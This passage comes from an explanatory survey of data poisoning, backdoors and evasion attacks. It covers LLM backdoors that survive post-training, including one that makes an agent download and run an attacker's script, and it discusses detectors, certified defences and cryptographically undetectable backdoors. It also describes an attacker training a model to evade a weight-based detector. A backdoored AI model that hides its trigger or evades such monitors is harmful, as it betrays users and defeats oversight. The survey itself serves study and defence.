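Their smaller experiments give some reason to doubt that it would. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. When they put all the poison at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to almost nothing. They also simulated safety training by teaching the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the backdoor's success close to zero, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 brought it below 30%.

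In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed a fine-tuning backdoor through the rest of post-training. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The attacker added a trigger to some of these requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) made the attack work more than 90% of the time.

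Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, then brought the success rate to nearly zero in all four models. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers.

Attackers can also poison those preferences. Sanderson and colleagues did this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers whenever the trigger appeared. On the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the earlier refusals (about 23 examples) raised it to 100%. With PPO, corrupting 5% of the preferences had almost no effect by itself, but it worked in the larger models when the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusals. The attack failed on the smallest model even with 10% of the preferences corrupted.

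The paper concludes from this that clean preference training only deactivates the fine-tuning backdoor and doesn't remove it. The deactivation is well supported, but the evidence that the backdoor remains is weaker. In the two-stage experiments, the poisoned preferences came directly after the poisoned fine-tuning, with no clean training in between that could have removed the backdoor. When a three-stage experiment put clean DPO in between, corrupted preferences in the final PPO stage could not restore the backdoor. The combined attacks may work simply because the poisoned preferences reach a model that still has the effects of the poisoned fine-tuning.

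Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got the opposite result with poison in the pretraining data. They trained Qwen3-style models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean post-training to make each model an agent that issues commands to a computer, through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server.

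One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was a company's name in a file path, which the victim's own request could contain. A prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. With the path trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, it succeeded on 10.5% after reinforcement learning. The success rates per attempt were lower, at 50.9% for the path and 1.8% for the rare string.

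Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations that demonstrated it. The conversations reached only 3.2% with the path trigger. Filters that look for suspicious transcripts could therefore miss the more effective poison.

The large gap between the two triggers may be partly due to the test prompts. The path appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading a script is natural. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks from which the researchers had excluded downloads and installations. They describe matched controls without the trigger only for the rare string. It would be useful to know how often the poisoned agent produces the command for a setup request without the company's name.

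### Comparing the persistence results

The attacks in the two 2026 studies had little in common, which may explain why the studies seem to contradict each other. The table compares both studies with the earlier results. The first three rows come from Zhang and colleagues, the fourth from Souly and colleagues, the fifth from Sanderson and colleagues and the last from Hu and colleagues.

| Planted behaviour | Stage and amount of poison | Parameters (billions) | Later clean training | Outcome |
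|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining, 0.1% | 0.6–7 | Fine-tuning, DPO | Survives |
| Repeating the prompt | Pretraining, 0.1% | 0.6–7 | Fine-tuning, DPO | Survives |
| Harmful answers | Pretraining, 0.1% | 0.6–7 | Fine-tuning, DPO | Does not survive |
| Switching to German | Resumed pretraining | 6.9 | English answers to German questions | Close to zero |
| Harmful answers | Fine-tuning, 0.5–2% of refusals | 1.7–8 | DPO or PPO | Close to zero |
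| Running a command | Pretraining, 0.1% | 0.6–4 | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Survives, more strongly in larger models |

Model size can't explain the difference, because both 2026 studies include models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Comparing the poison rates is misleading, since 0.1% of a pretraining corpus is far more data than 2% of a few thousand refusals. Hu and colleagues' figures imply that each poisoned document had about 200 tokens, so their main attack used around 500,000 documents. Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning attack used 90 examples or fewer in most experiments. Perhaps a backdoor is harder to remove when it is trained on so many examples.

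The planted behaviour probably matters as well. Both studies ran DPO on safety preferences from the same Anthropic collection, which teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor changed that same behaviour, whereas few of the preferences would bear on shell commands. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the backdoor for harmful answers disappeared even though they had planted it during pretraining. The German questions fit it too, because they trained the model directly against the planted habit.

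It can't be a complete explanation, because Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning data included tens of thousands of correct commands and the backdoor survived them. Souly and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training, particularly in larger models. The two papers don't conflict, but neither shows which difference between them is decisive. To find out, someone would need to plant the same behaviour at both stages, with equal amounts of poison, and then apply the same post-training.

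Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with model size. For the path trigger, the final success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from smallest model to largest. The trend is clear, although results for the middle model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across random seeds. All three models trained on the same amount of clean text with the same poison, so the difference is due to model size alone. The experiment doesn't test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents still works as the corpus grows.

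A few smaller runs in the same paper used fixed numbers of poisoned documents, with a corpus matched to each model. With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded at any of the three model sizes, but those documents were short and contained about 50,000 tokens in total, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. A set of 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is closer to their total, and it produced success on at most 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the final success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in order of model size. Each figure comes from a single run, and the results are too erratic to show whether the required number is constant for this behaviour, but they do show that it is much higher than 250.

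Souly and colleagues listed the persistence of their backdoors through realistic post-training as an open question. The paper's literature review says that the backdoors survived fine-tuning and DPO, but Souly and colleagues reported no such result.

### False facts without a trigger

An attacker who wants to mislead ordinary users can't rely on a trigger and has to change the model's normal answers instead.

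Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack tried this with 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. The poisoned text consistently favoured one product or gave the wrong answer to a factual question, such as which of two rivers is longer. The researchers wrote 50 versions of each question, used 40 to poison the data and kept 10 for the test. They counted the attack as successful when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its alternative. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the preference carried over to new wordings and persisted after post-training. This is a fairly lenient test, because a small shift in probability can reverse the order of two answers without making the model give the planted one every time.

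In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation, which made the model more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned model scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no warning of the problem.

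The constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found probably doesn't carry over to false facts, because genuine text about the same subject contradicts them. A well-known fact is like "meeting" in the toy filter, and an obscure one is closer to "xq7". The poison's share of the whole corpus is then a poor guide to an attacker's chances, and its share of the text about the subject should matter more. That would also make the data voids that Pravda's stories fill in search results attractive targets for training-data poisoning.

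### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reviewer can find a false statement by reading the training data, but not the kind of influence described in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that broke the required format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models.

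A little calculus shows why the shared starting point matters. Let both models begin with parameters $w_0$, and let the trait change the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\delta$. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters at $w_0$. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its parameters change by

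$$\Delta w=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \langle \Delta w,\delta\rangle=\eta\,\|J\delta\|^{2}\ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is a positive step size. The student's step is never directed away from the teacher's change, and it has a component towards it unless $J\delta$ is zero. The input can be about anything, including numbers. A student with a different starting point has a different $J$, and the argument no longer applies. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for a single small step, which doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear after a full training run.

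Removing every suspicious sentence from model-generated data may not make it safe from poisoning. The attacker needs a teacher model built from the same base model as the victim's. This is a serious obstacle if the base model is private, but not if it is open, because anyone can download it.

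## Defences against poisoned training data

Before training, defenders can check where the data came from and remove suspect examples. During training, they can limit how much any single example influences the model. After training, they can search the model for backdoors.

### Provenance and hashes

A provenance record lists where each example came from, who collected it and when, and what anyone has changed since. It is mainly useful after an operator discovers that one contributor supplied poisoned data, because the operator can then find and remove everything else from the same source. The record doesn't show that an example is clean.

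A modern cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its hash. Changing a single pixel of an image gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The maintainer of a dataset publishes the hash of each image, and users recompute it after downloading and discard any file that doesn't match. This defeats an attacker who buys an expired domain and serves new images from it. But a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the maintainer computed the hash, so a Wikipedia snapshot that already contained a false statement at that point will still match.

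### Removing suspicious examples

Data sanitization means checking the content of the training data for poisoned examples. It relies on those examples being different from ordinary ones, as Vassilev and colleagues say they typically are. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tests five such detectors. Each gives every example a suspicion score. The defender discards the highest-scoring examples in each class (5% in the paper's experiments) and trains on the rest.

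| Detector | Suspicion score of an example |
|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from the average of its class |
| Slab | Distance from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | Loss under a model trained on all the data |
| SVD | Size of the part that lies outside the main directions of variation in the data |
| k-NN | Distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour |

The defender has no clean copy of the data, so all five detectors compute their averages, directions and neighbours from data that includes the poison.

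RONI, a method Nelson and colleagues introduced for spam filters, measures an example's effect instead. The defender trains the filter with and without the example, and excludes it if adding it lowers accuracy. This works well against dictionary emails, which contain so many words that a single email can do measurable harm. It works less well when the harm is spread over many examples. In the toy filter, one planted "meeting" email raises the word's score only from 0.07 to 0.10, so ordinary letters about meetings still get through and RONI does not exclude the planted email. If the defender tests each email separately against the same trusted set, all 64 can pass, although together they raise the word's score above 0.5. RONI also doesn't help against a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged, and retraining once per example takes a lot of computation.

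The spectral-signature method is designed for backdoors. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data and then, for each class, takes the network's features $\phi(x_i)$ and their average $\mu$. Let $v$ be the direction along which the features vary most. The score of an example is

$$\big((\phi(x_i)-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again from scratch. The method relies on backdoored images sharing a strong feature, the trigger, which the rest of the class lacks. If they make up a share $p$ of the class and the trigger shifts their features by a distance $d$, they add $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. Suppose $d$ is 10 and the largest ordinary variance in the class, perhaps from differences in lighting, is 4. With 10% poison, the trigger adds 9 and $v$ points mostly towards the trigger. With 1%, it adds only 0.99,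 so $v$ points mostly towards the lighting differences and the method discards oddly lit photographs. Vassilev and colleagues likewise report that sanitization works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. The 20 poisons in the *Checkerboard* attack would be 0.4% of one CIFAR-10 class.

### Why coordinated poison passes

Outlier detectors work well on faults that occur independently, such as bad sensor readings. But an attacker can coordinate the planted examples, and Koh and colleagues found that this was enough to defeat all five detectors they tested.

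A few planted points close together can distort the scores of some detectors. A planted email far from all genuine mail looks suspicious on its own, but its k-NN score is low if several other planted emails lie right beside it. Grouping the poison also makes the SVD detector more likely to count the poison's direction among the main ones, and the loss detector's model more likely to fit the poison. Grouping need not weaken the attack. For support vector machines and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues prove that if the detector's permitted region is fixed and convex, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can do whatever a more scattered set of the same size can.

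The L2 and slab detectors are harder to shift with poison. If an attacker adds 3% poison to a dataset with two equal classes and puts all of it in one class, the poison makes up 5.7% of that class and can move the class average by only about 5.7% of the distance the detector permits. To pass, the poison has to stay about as close to the class average as genuine data does.

That still leaves the attacker a lot of room when there are many features. Suppose genuine emails each differ from the average by 0.1 in each of 5,000 features. Their distance from the average is $\sqrt{5{,}000\times 0.1^2}$, or about 7.1. A planted email can match the average in all features but one and differ by 7 in that one, seventy times as much as any genuine email. The L2 detector gives it a slightly lower score than the genuine emails, but it shifts the model much more in the direction the attacker wants.

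With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried did not get past the detectors, so sanitization stops an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. The researchers also found that regularization can increase the damage, even though it limits the size of a model's weights and so seems protective.

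The experiments favoured the attacker, who knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. The main results also concern linear models and automatic filters. The planted emails in the Enron test were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical message, which a person might have noticed.

### Limiting the influence of each example

Instead of deciding in advance which examples are bad, a learner can decide during training. A trimmed loss counts only the $n$ examples that the model fits best:

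$$\min_{w}\;\min_{I\subset S,\;|I|=n}\;\sum_{i\in I}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big).$$

In practice the learner trains on everything, keeps the $n$ examples with the lowest loss, trains on those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. With the 99 values of 0.5 and the planted value of 1,000, the first average is 10.5, which is 10 away from each genuine value and 989.5 away from the planted one. Dropping the worst-fitting value brings the average back to 0.5. Jagielski and colleagues used a trimmed loss against their own attacks on regression. Trimming has the same weakness that Koh and colleagues exploited in the loss detector, which is that carefully chosen poison can fit the poisoned model well. The defender also has to guess how many examples to drop, and may lose unusual but genuine ones.

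Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising the poison. It was developed to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its data, and it does this by limiting how much any record can affect the result. Let $M$ be a randomized training procedure, and let $S$ and $S'$ be datasets that differ in $k$ records. In the strictest form of the definition, every set $O$ of possible models satisfies

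$$P[M(S)\in O]\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}\,P[M(S')\in O],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the privacy parameter. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and clean training would produce a model that suits the attacker 1% of the time. Ten poisoned examples can raise this to at most 2.7%. With fifty, the factor is 148 and the bound exceeds 100%, so the guarantee is empty.

Learners usually achieve differential privacy by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise at every step, which tends to lower accuracy. Organizations therefore often choose a large $\varepsilon$. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US Census release, which used an $\varepsilon$ of 19.61. At that value the factor for a single record is over 300 million, which gives no useful guarantee against poisoning. The bound describes the worst case, though, and capped gradients may still help against attacks that rely on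 a few extreme examples.

### Certification by vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated amount of tampering can't change a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides such a proof by splitting the training data into disjoint parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions by vote. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so inserting one example doesn't move any of the others.

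Suppose 100 models vote and the leading label wins by 70 to 30. A poisoned example goes into only one part of the training data, so it can change at most one vote. Changing a vote from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so after 19 poisoned examples the leader still wins by at least 51 to 49. A twentieth could tie the vote. In the version that *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes, the label with the lower number wins a tie, so the twentieth example can change the result only if the runner-up has the lower number.

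The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. It also covers deleted examples, so the defence is one of the few against poisoning that also apply to withheld data. An altered example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so it may change two votes. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors as long as the trigger alone wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

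Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on MNIST (about 0.8% of the training set), but against only nine on CIFAR-10 (about 0.02%). A guarantee against nine examples gives little protection, because researchers have planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models with 20 images.

The defence reduces accuracy because each model is trained on so little data. To withstand more than 500 insertions, the leading class must be more than 1,000 votes ahead, so there must be over 1,000 models, with an average of fewer than 60 MNIST images each. A model can learn something about handwritten digits from that few images, and the vote corrects many of the individual models' mistakes. Learning to classify photographs from so few examples is harder.

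This trade-off may be unavoidable. According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, a learner with $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. Splitting the data into $N/n$ parts and training the most data-efficient learner available on each part comes within a constant factor of that limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by letting each example contribute to several models in a fixed pattern, but if the conjecture is true, such refinements can improve only the constant factor.

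The drawback is even clearer with large language models. Guaranteeing an answer against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would take at least 500 models. Splitting the experiment's largest corpus among 500 models would leave each with about 520 million tokens instead of 260 billion. Voting on free text is also difficult, because two models rarely write the same answer.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

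Someone who downloads a model may never see its training data and has to examine the model itself. Trigger reconstruction, which began with a method called Neural Cleanse, searches for a small change that sends every input to the same label. For each label $y$ it solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1 ,$$

where the mask $m$ marks which pixels to replace, $\Delta$ holds their new values, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large masks. Turning every picture into a "7" normally requires changing a lot of pixels. If one label needs only a tiny patch, that patch is probably a trigger. The method assumes a fixed pattern in a fixed place, so triggers that move or adapt to the picture are harder to find.

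Activation clustering needs the training data as well. The defender collects the network's internal activations for all the examples with one label and sorts them into clusters. The network arrives at "7" differently for genuine sevens than for marked pictures relabelled as "7", so the two groups may form separate clusters. Vassilev and colleagues note that neither this method nor spectral signatures worked against correctly labelled backdoor poison in malware classifiers. They also describe detectors that learn to tell clean models from backdoored ones, which can require thousands of specially trained models as examples.

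Every such method needs some assumption about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues, as summarized by Vassilev and colleagues, showed that without such an assumption, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally. If all the photographs of one breed of dog show a red collar, no one can tell from the data alone whether an attacker put it there.

### Detectors for language models

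A language model has no short list of labels to test, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. In 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that narrows the search. Models memorize some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples especially readily when the prompt contains only the markers that normally open a conversation. The scanner collects this output, picks out recurring fragments and tests each one. A fragment is a likely trigger if it draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer almost completely predictable. Part of a trigger phrase often activates the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

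*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports the scanner's results on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in most of the six models trained to write insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a detector that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about once in 18 tries. Even a 1% rate would be awkward for a model hub where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, because the scanner would flag about ten clean models for every backdoored one.

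A trigger that isn't a fixed phrase may leave less to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memory idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the sampling step of Microsoft's scanner.

A defender can sometimes detect a backdoor from a suspect model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of its fine-tuned version and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore calculates how many standard deviations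 each token's score is from its average in a few clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. A version of the test that detects backdoors without identifying the trigger flagged none of six clean models.

The models in those tests had fewer than 500 million parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but only moderately better than chance at 7 billion. More seriously, an attacker who knew the statistic and trained the model to keep it low escaped detection every time, without weakening the backdoor or lowering accuracy on clean inputs.

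Users who can only send queries have fewer options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts to try to make it produce its own trigger. Across six backdoored models, this found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, against 0.83% for repeating the same prompt, but neither method found anything in one of the models. Feeding answers back also gave false alarms in 2 of 1,185 rounds (0.17%) on clean models. If that rate applied equally to all models, about 29% of 200-round scans would raise a false alarm, but both of the observed ones came from the same model, Llama-3.2.

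An operator can also watch for triggers while the model is in use. *SpecGuard* (2026) relies on speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a language model, in which a small draft model proposes the next tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. A clean draft model usually wouldn't predict a backdoored answer, so the acceptance rate drops. At most 0.3% of triggered queries had acceptance rates in the normal range. False alarms come mainly from short, ordinary answers that the draft model predicts badly. The method may fail if the draft model has the same backdoor, which could happen if both models learned from the same poisoned data.

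Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations have also done well in controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites some that scored above 99% at detecting when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, where chance is 50%. Those tests used deliberately built backdoors, and the scores don't show how well a detector would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

### Removing a backdoor

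The surest remedy is to remove the poisoned data and retrain the model from scratch, but this is expensive and requires finding the poisoned data first. After an incident, poison forensics can help by tracing a bad output back to the training examples responsible.

Continuing to train the model on clean data takes less compute but is less reliable. In earlier experiments, further training removed some language-model backdoors but not others. In Khilar's tests, the backdoors still worked 99% of the time after one pass over clean fine-tuning data.

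If the defender has recovered part of the trigger, the simplest response may be to delete it from incoming prompts. Across six of Khilar's backdoors, this cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. Editing the weights to ignore the same token cut the rate to 10% and slightly lowered accuracy, but the edit stays with the model when someone copies it.

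Finding the part of a network that detects a trigger doesn't always make it possible to remove the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but such features don't necessarily control the model's response. Suppressing other features, in the information passed from layer to layer, could stop the switch.

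### Undetectable backdoors

Better detectors can't fully solve the problem if an attacker controls the training itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell a service that gets any application approved after a tiny change, such as a different last digit in the requested amount.

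One backdoor constructed by Goldwasser and colleagues adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model behaves normally unless certain small details of a loan application form a valid signature, and then it reverses its decision. A bank that can only query the model has no practical way to find an input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor, because doing so would require forging a signature. Seeing one backdoored application doesn't help the bank make another. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that it can survive gradient descent.

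Someone who inspected the network might notice the signature check. Another construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that has the training data and all the weights. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the correct data, but replaces its random numbers with chosen ones that look random. The proof covers random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through random waves and trains only a final layer. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, an assumption that cryptographers also rely on. A similar result holds for a simple network with one hidden layer.

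*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to a large class of deep feedforward networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. The clean and backdoored models come from distributions separated by a very small total variation distance $d$. A detector given one or the other with equal chance guesses correctly with probability at most $(1+d)/2$, barely better than tossing a coin. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs, which is a narrower ability than getting chosen loans approved.

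None of these attackers is limited to supplying data. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves doubt that data poisoning could produce an undetectable backdoor, because methods such as spectral signatures find traces of it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turns part of this doubt into a proof. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and suppose the attacker conveys this rule to the model only through the labels of a poisoned sample $S$. If the attack works, then

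$$h_S(x)=B\big(\text{Train}(S),x\big)$$

agrees with $V(x)$ on most inputs, where $B$ reports whether the backdoor fires. Successful poisoning has therefore taught the model the rule, and a defender with an equally large labelled sample can learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way at all. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack and reconstruction either both worked or both failed.

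The proof doesn't cover clean-label attacks that optimize the examples themselves, such as gradient matching. It also assumes that the defender has a representative sample of triggered inputs, which defenders usually lack. So the result rules out a secret that only the attacker could ever learn, but it doesn't provide a way to find the first triggered input.

A customer who can't trust the company that trains a model has to verify the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training alone, and the approach doesn't work well if the customer is also paying the company to choose the algorithm.

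### Legal and official requirements

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers the security of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, these systems will need, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. The article names data poisoning and requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but it doesn't prescribe a method or a detection rate.

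In the United States, defences against data poisoning are mostly recommended rather than required. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and abroad issued joint guidance on AI data security in 2025 for federal agencies, companies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the guidance recommends verifying the provenance of data during collection and controlling its quality. NIST's report, which is also voluntary, recommends provenance checks, access controls and sanitization against targeted poisoning, but warns that such attacks are notoriously hard to defend against. Provenance checks are most useful when someone has tampered with a trusted source. They are much less useful against attackers who publish poisoned text on their own websites, because the record will correctly show where the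 text came from.

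## Hiding or changing features to mislead a deployed model

An attacker who can't reach the training data can change the input instead. Evasion means finding the cheapest change to an input that changes the model's decision and still leaves the attacker with what they need. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek gave every feature a price. Let $x^a$ be the message a spammer would most like to send, $a_i$ the cost of changing its $i$th feature by one unit, and $K$ the set of messages that still do their job. The spammer then wants

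$$\min_{x\in K}\;\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=\text{legitimate}.$$

For an advertisement, $K$ contains the messages that people can still read; for malware, the files that still run; and for a phishing page, which imitates a real site to steal passwords, the pages that still convince visitors. Many experiments leave $K$ out or replace it with a limit on how many pixels may change, which is one reason laboratory results and reports from practice look so different.

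### Removing, imitating, adding noise and re-encoding

Spammers had tried most of the basic ways to hide or change features by 2004, when Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* sorted their tricks into classes. A spammer can remove a feature that marks a message as spam, for instance by splitting a suspicious word with spaces. They can imitate harmless mail by using words such as "meeting". They can add random words or meaningless formatting tags without knowing which will help. Or they can leave the content alone and change its encoding.

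Look-alike characters are an example of re-encoding. The Latin "p" and the Cyrillic "р" look the same in most fonts, but computers store them as different characters. If a spammer writes "prize" with the Cyrillic letter, the toy filter treats it as an unknown word, just as it did "pr1ze", but readers can't see the change. A defender can convert look-alikes to a standard form before counting words, or treat a word that mixes alphabets as suspicious.

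Malware authors use packers to hide a program's features from scanners. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short loader, which restores the original in memory when someone runs the file. A scanner that reads only the stored file finds the loader and a block of seemingly random bytes, although the program does what it did before. Blocking every packed file would also block legitimate software, which some publishers pack to save space or discourage copying. The scanner can run the file on an isolated machine and examine its memory, but this takes longer.

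### Good words

Spammers already commonly added innocent words to their messages to get past filters when Lowd and Meek measured how many words it takes, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression that fits the weights of all the words together instead of estimating each one separately. They set both filters' thresholds to block 10% of legitimate mail, a rate they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

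Adding random dictionary words to spam made it look more like spam to the filter, because so much spam already contained such words that an average one was slight evidence of spam. Adding common English words helped spam get through, but a typical blocked message needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them. Choosing words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer can do this without any access to the filter.

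A spammer who can send test messages does even better. The spammer starts with one legitimate message and one spam message and changes one word at a time until two messages differ by a single word and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The spammer then adds each dictionary word in turn to the message that is barely classified as spam. If the message gets through, the word is good. A longer version of the search also compares the good words with incriminating ones to find the strongest good words. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

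| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Quick search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Search for the strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The first row slightly overstates how well a spammer without access to the filter would do, because the spammer wouldn't know which source of words to use. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy. The number of test messages also matters. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

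The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when not under attack, but it was much easier to defeat by searching for good words. Adding its strongest good word moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold for getting through, against 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger preference for small weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. Frequent retraining was the only defense that proved effective in their tests.

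### Small changes to many inputs

A spammer makes a few large changes. Someone attacking an image classifier can instead change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Take a linear model that computes the score $s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$ and answers "class A" if the score is positive. The attacker may shift each of the $n$ inputs by at most $e$, the perturbation budget. To lower the score as much as possible, they shift each input against the sign of its weight:

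$$s\big(x-e\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big)=s(x)-e\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|.$$

Each shift changes the score very little, but all of them push it in the same direction. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1. Each input averages 0.01 in class A and −0.01 in class B, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. One input alone is almost no evidence of the class, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 100 in class A with a standard deviation of 100, so the model correctly classifies 84% of class A examples.

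The attacker lowers every input by 0.02, a fiftieth of its normal variation. The score falls by 200, to an average of −100, and the model recognises only 16% of class A. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 2. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the attack would only reduce recognition from 54% to 46%.

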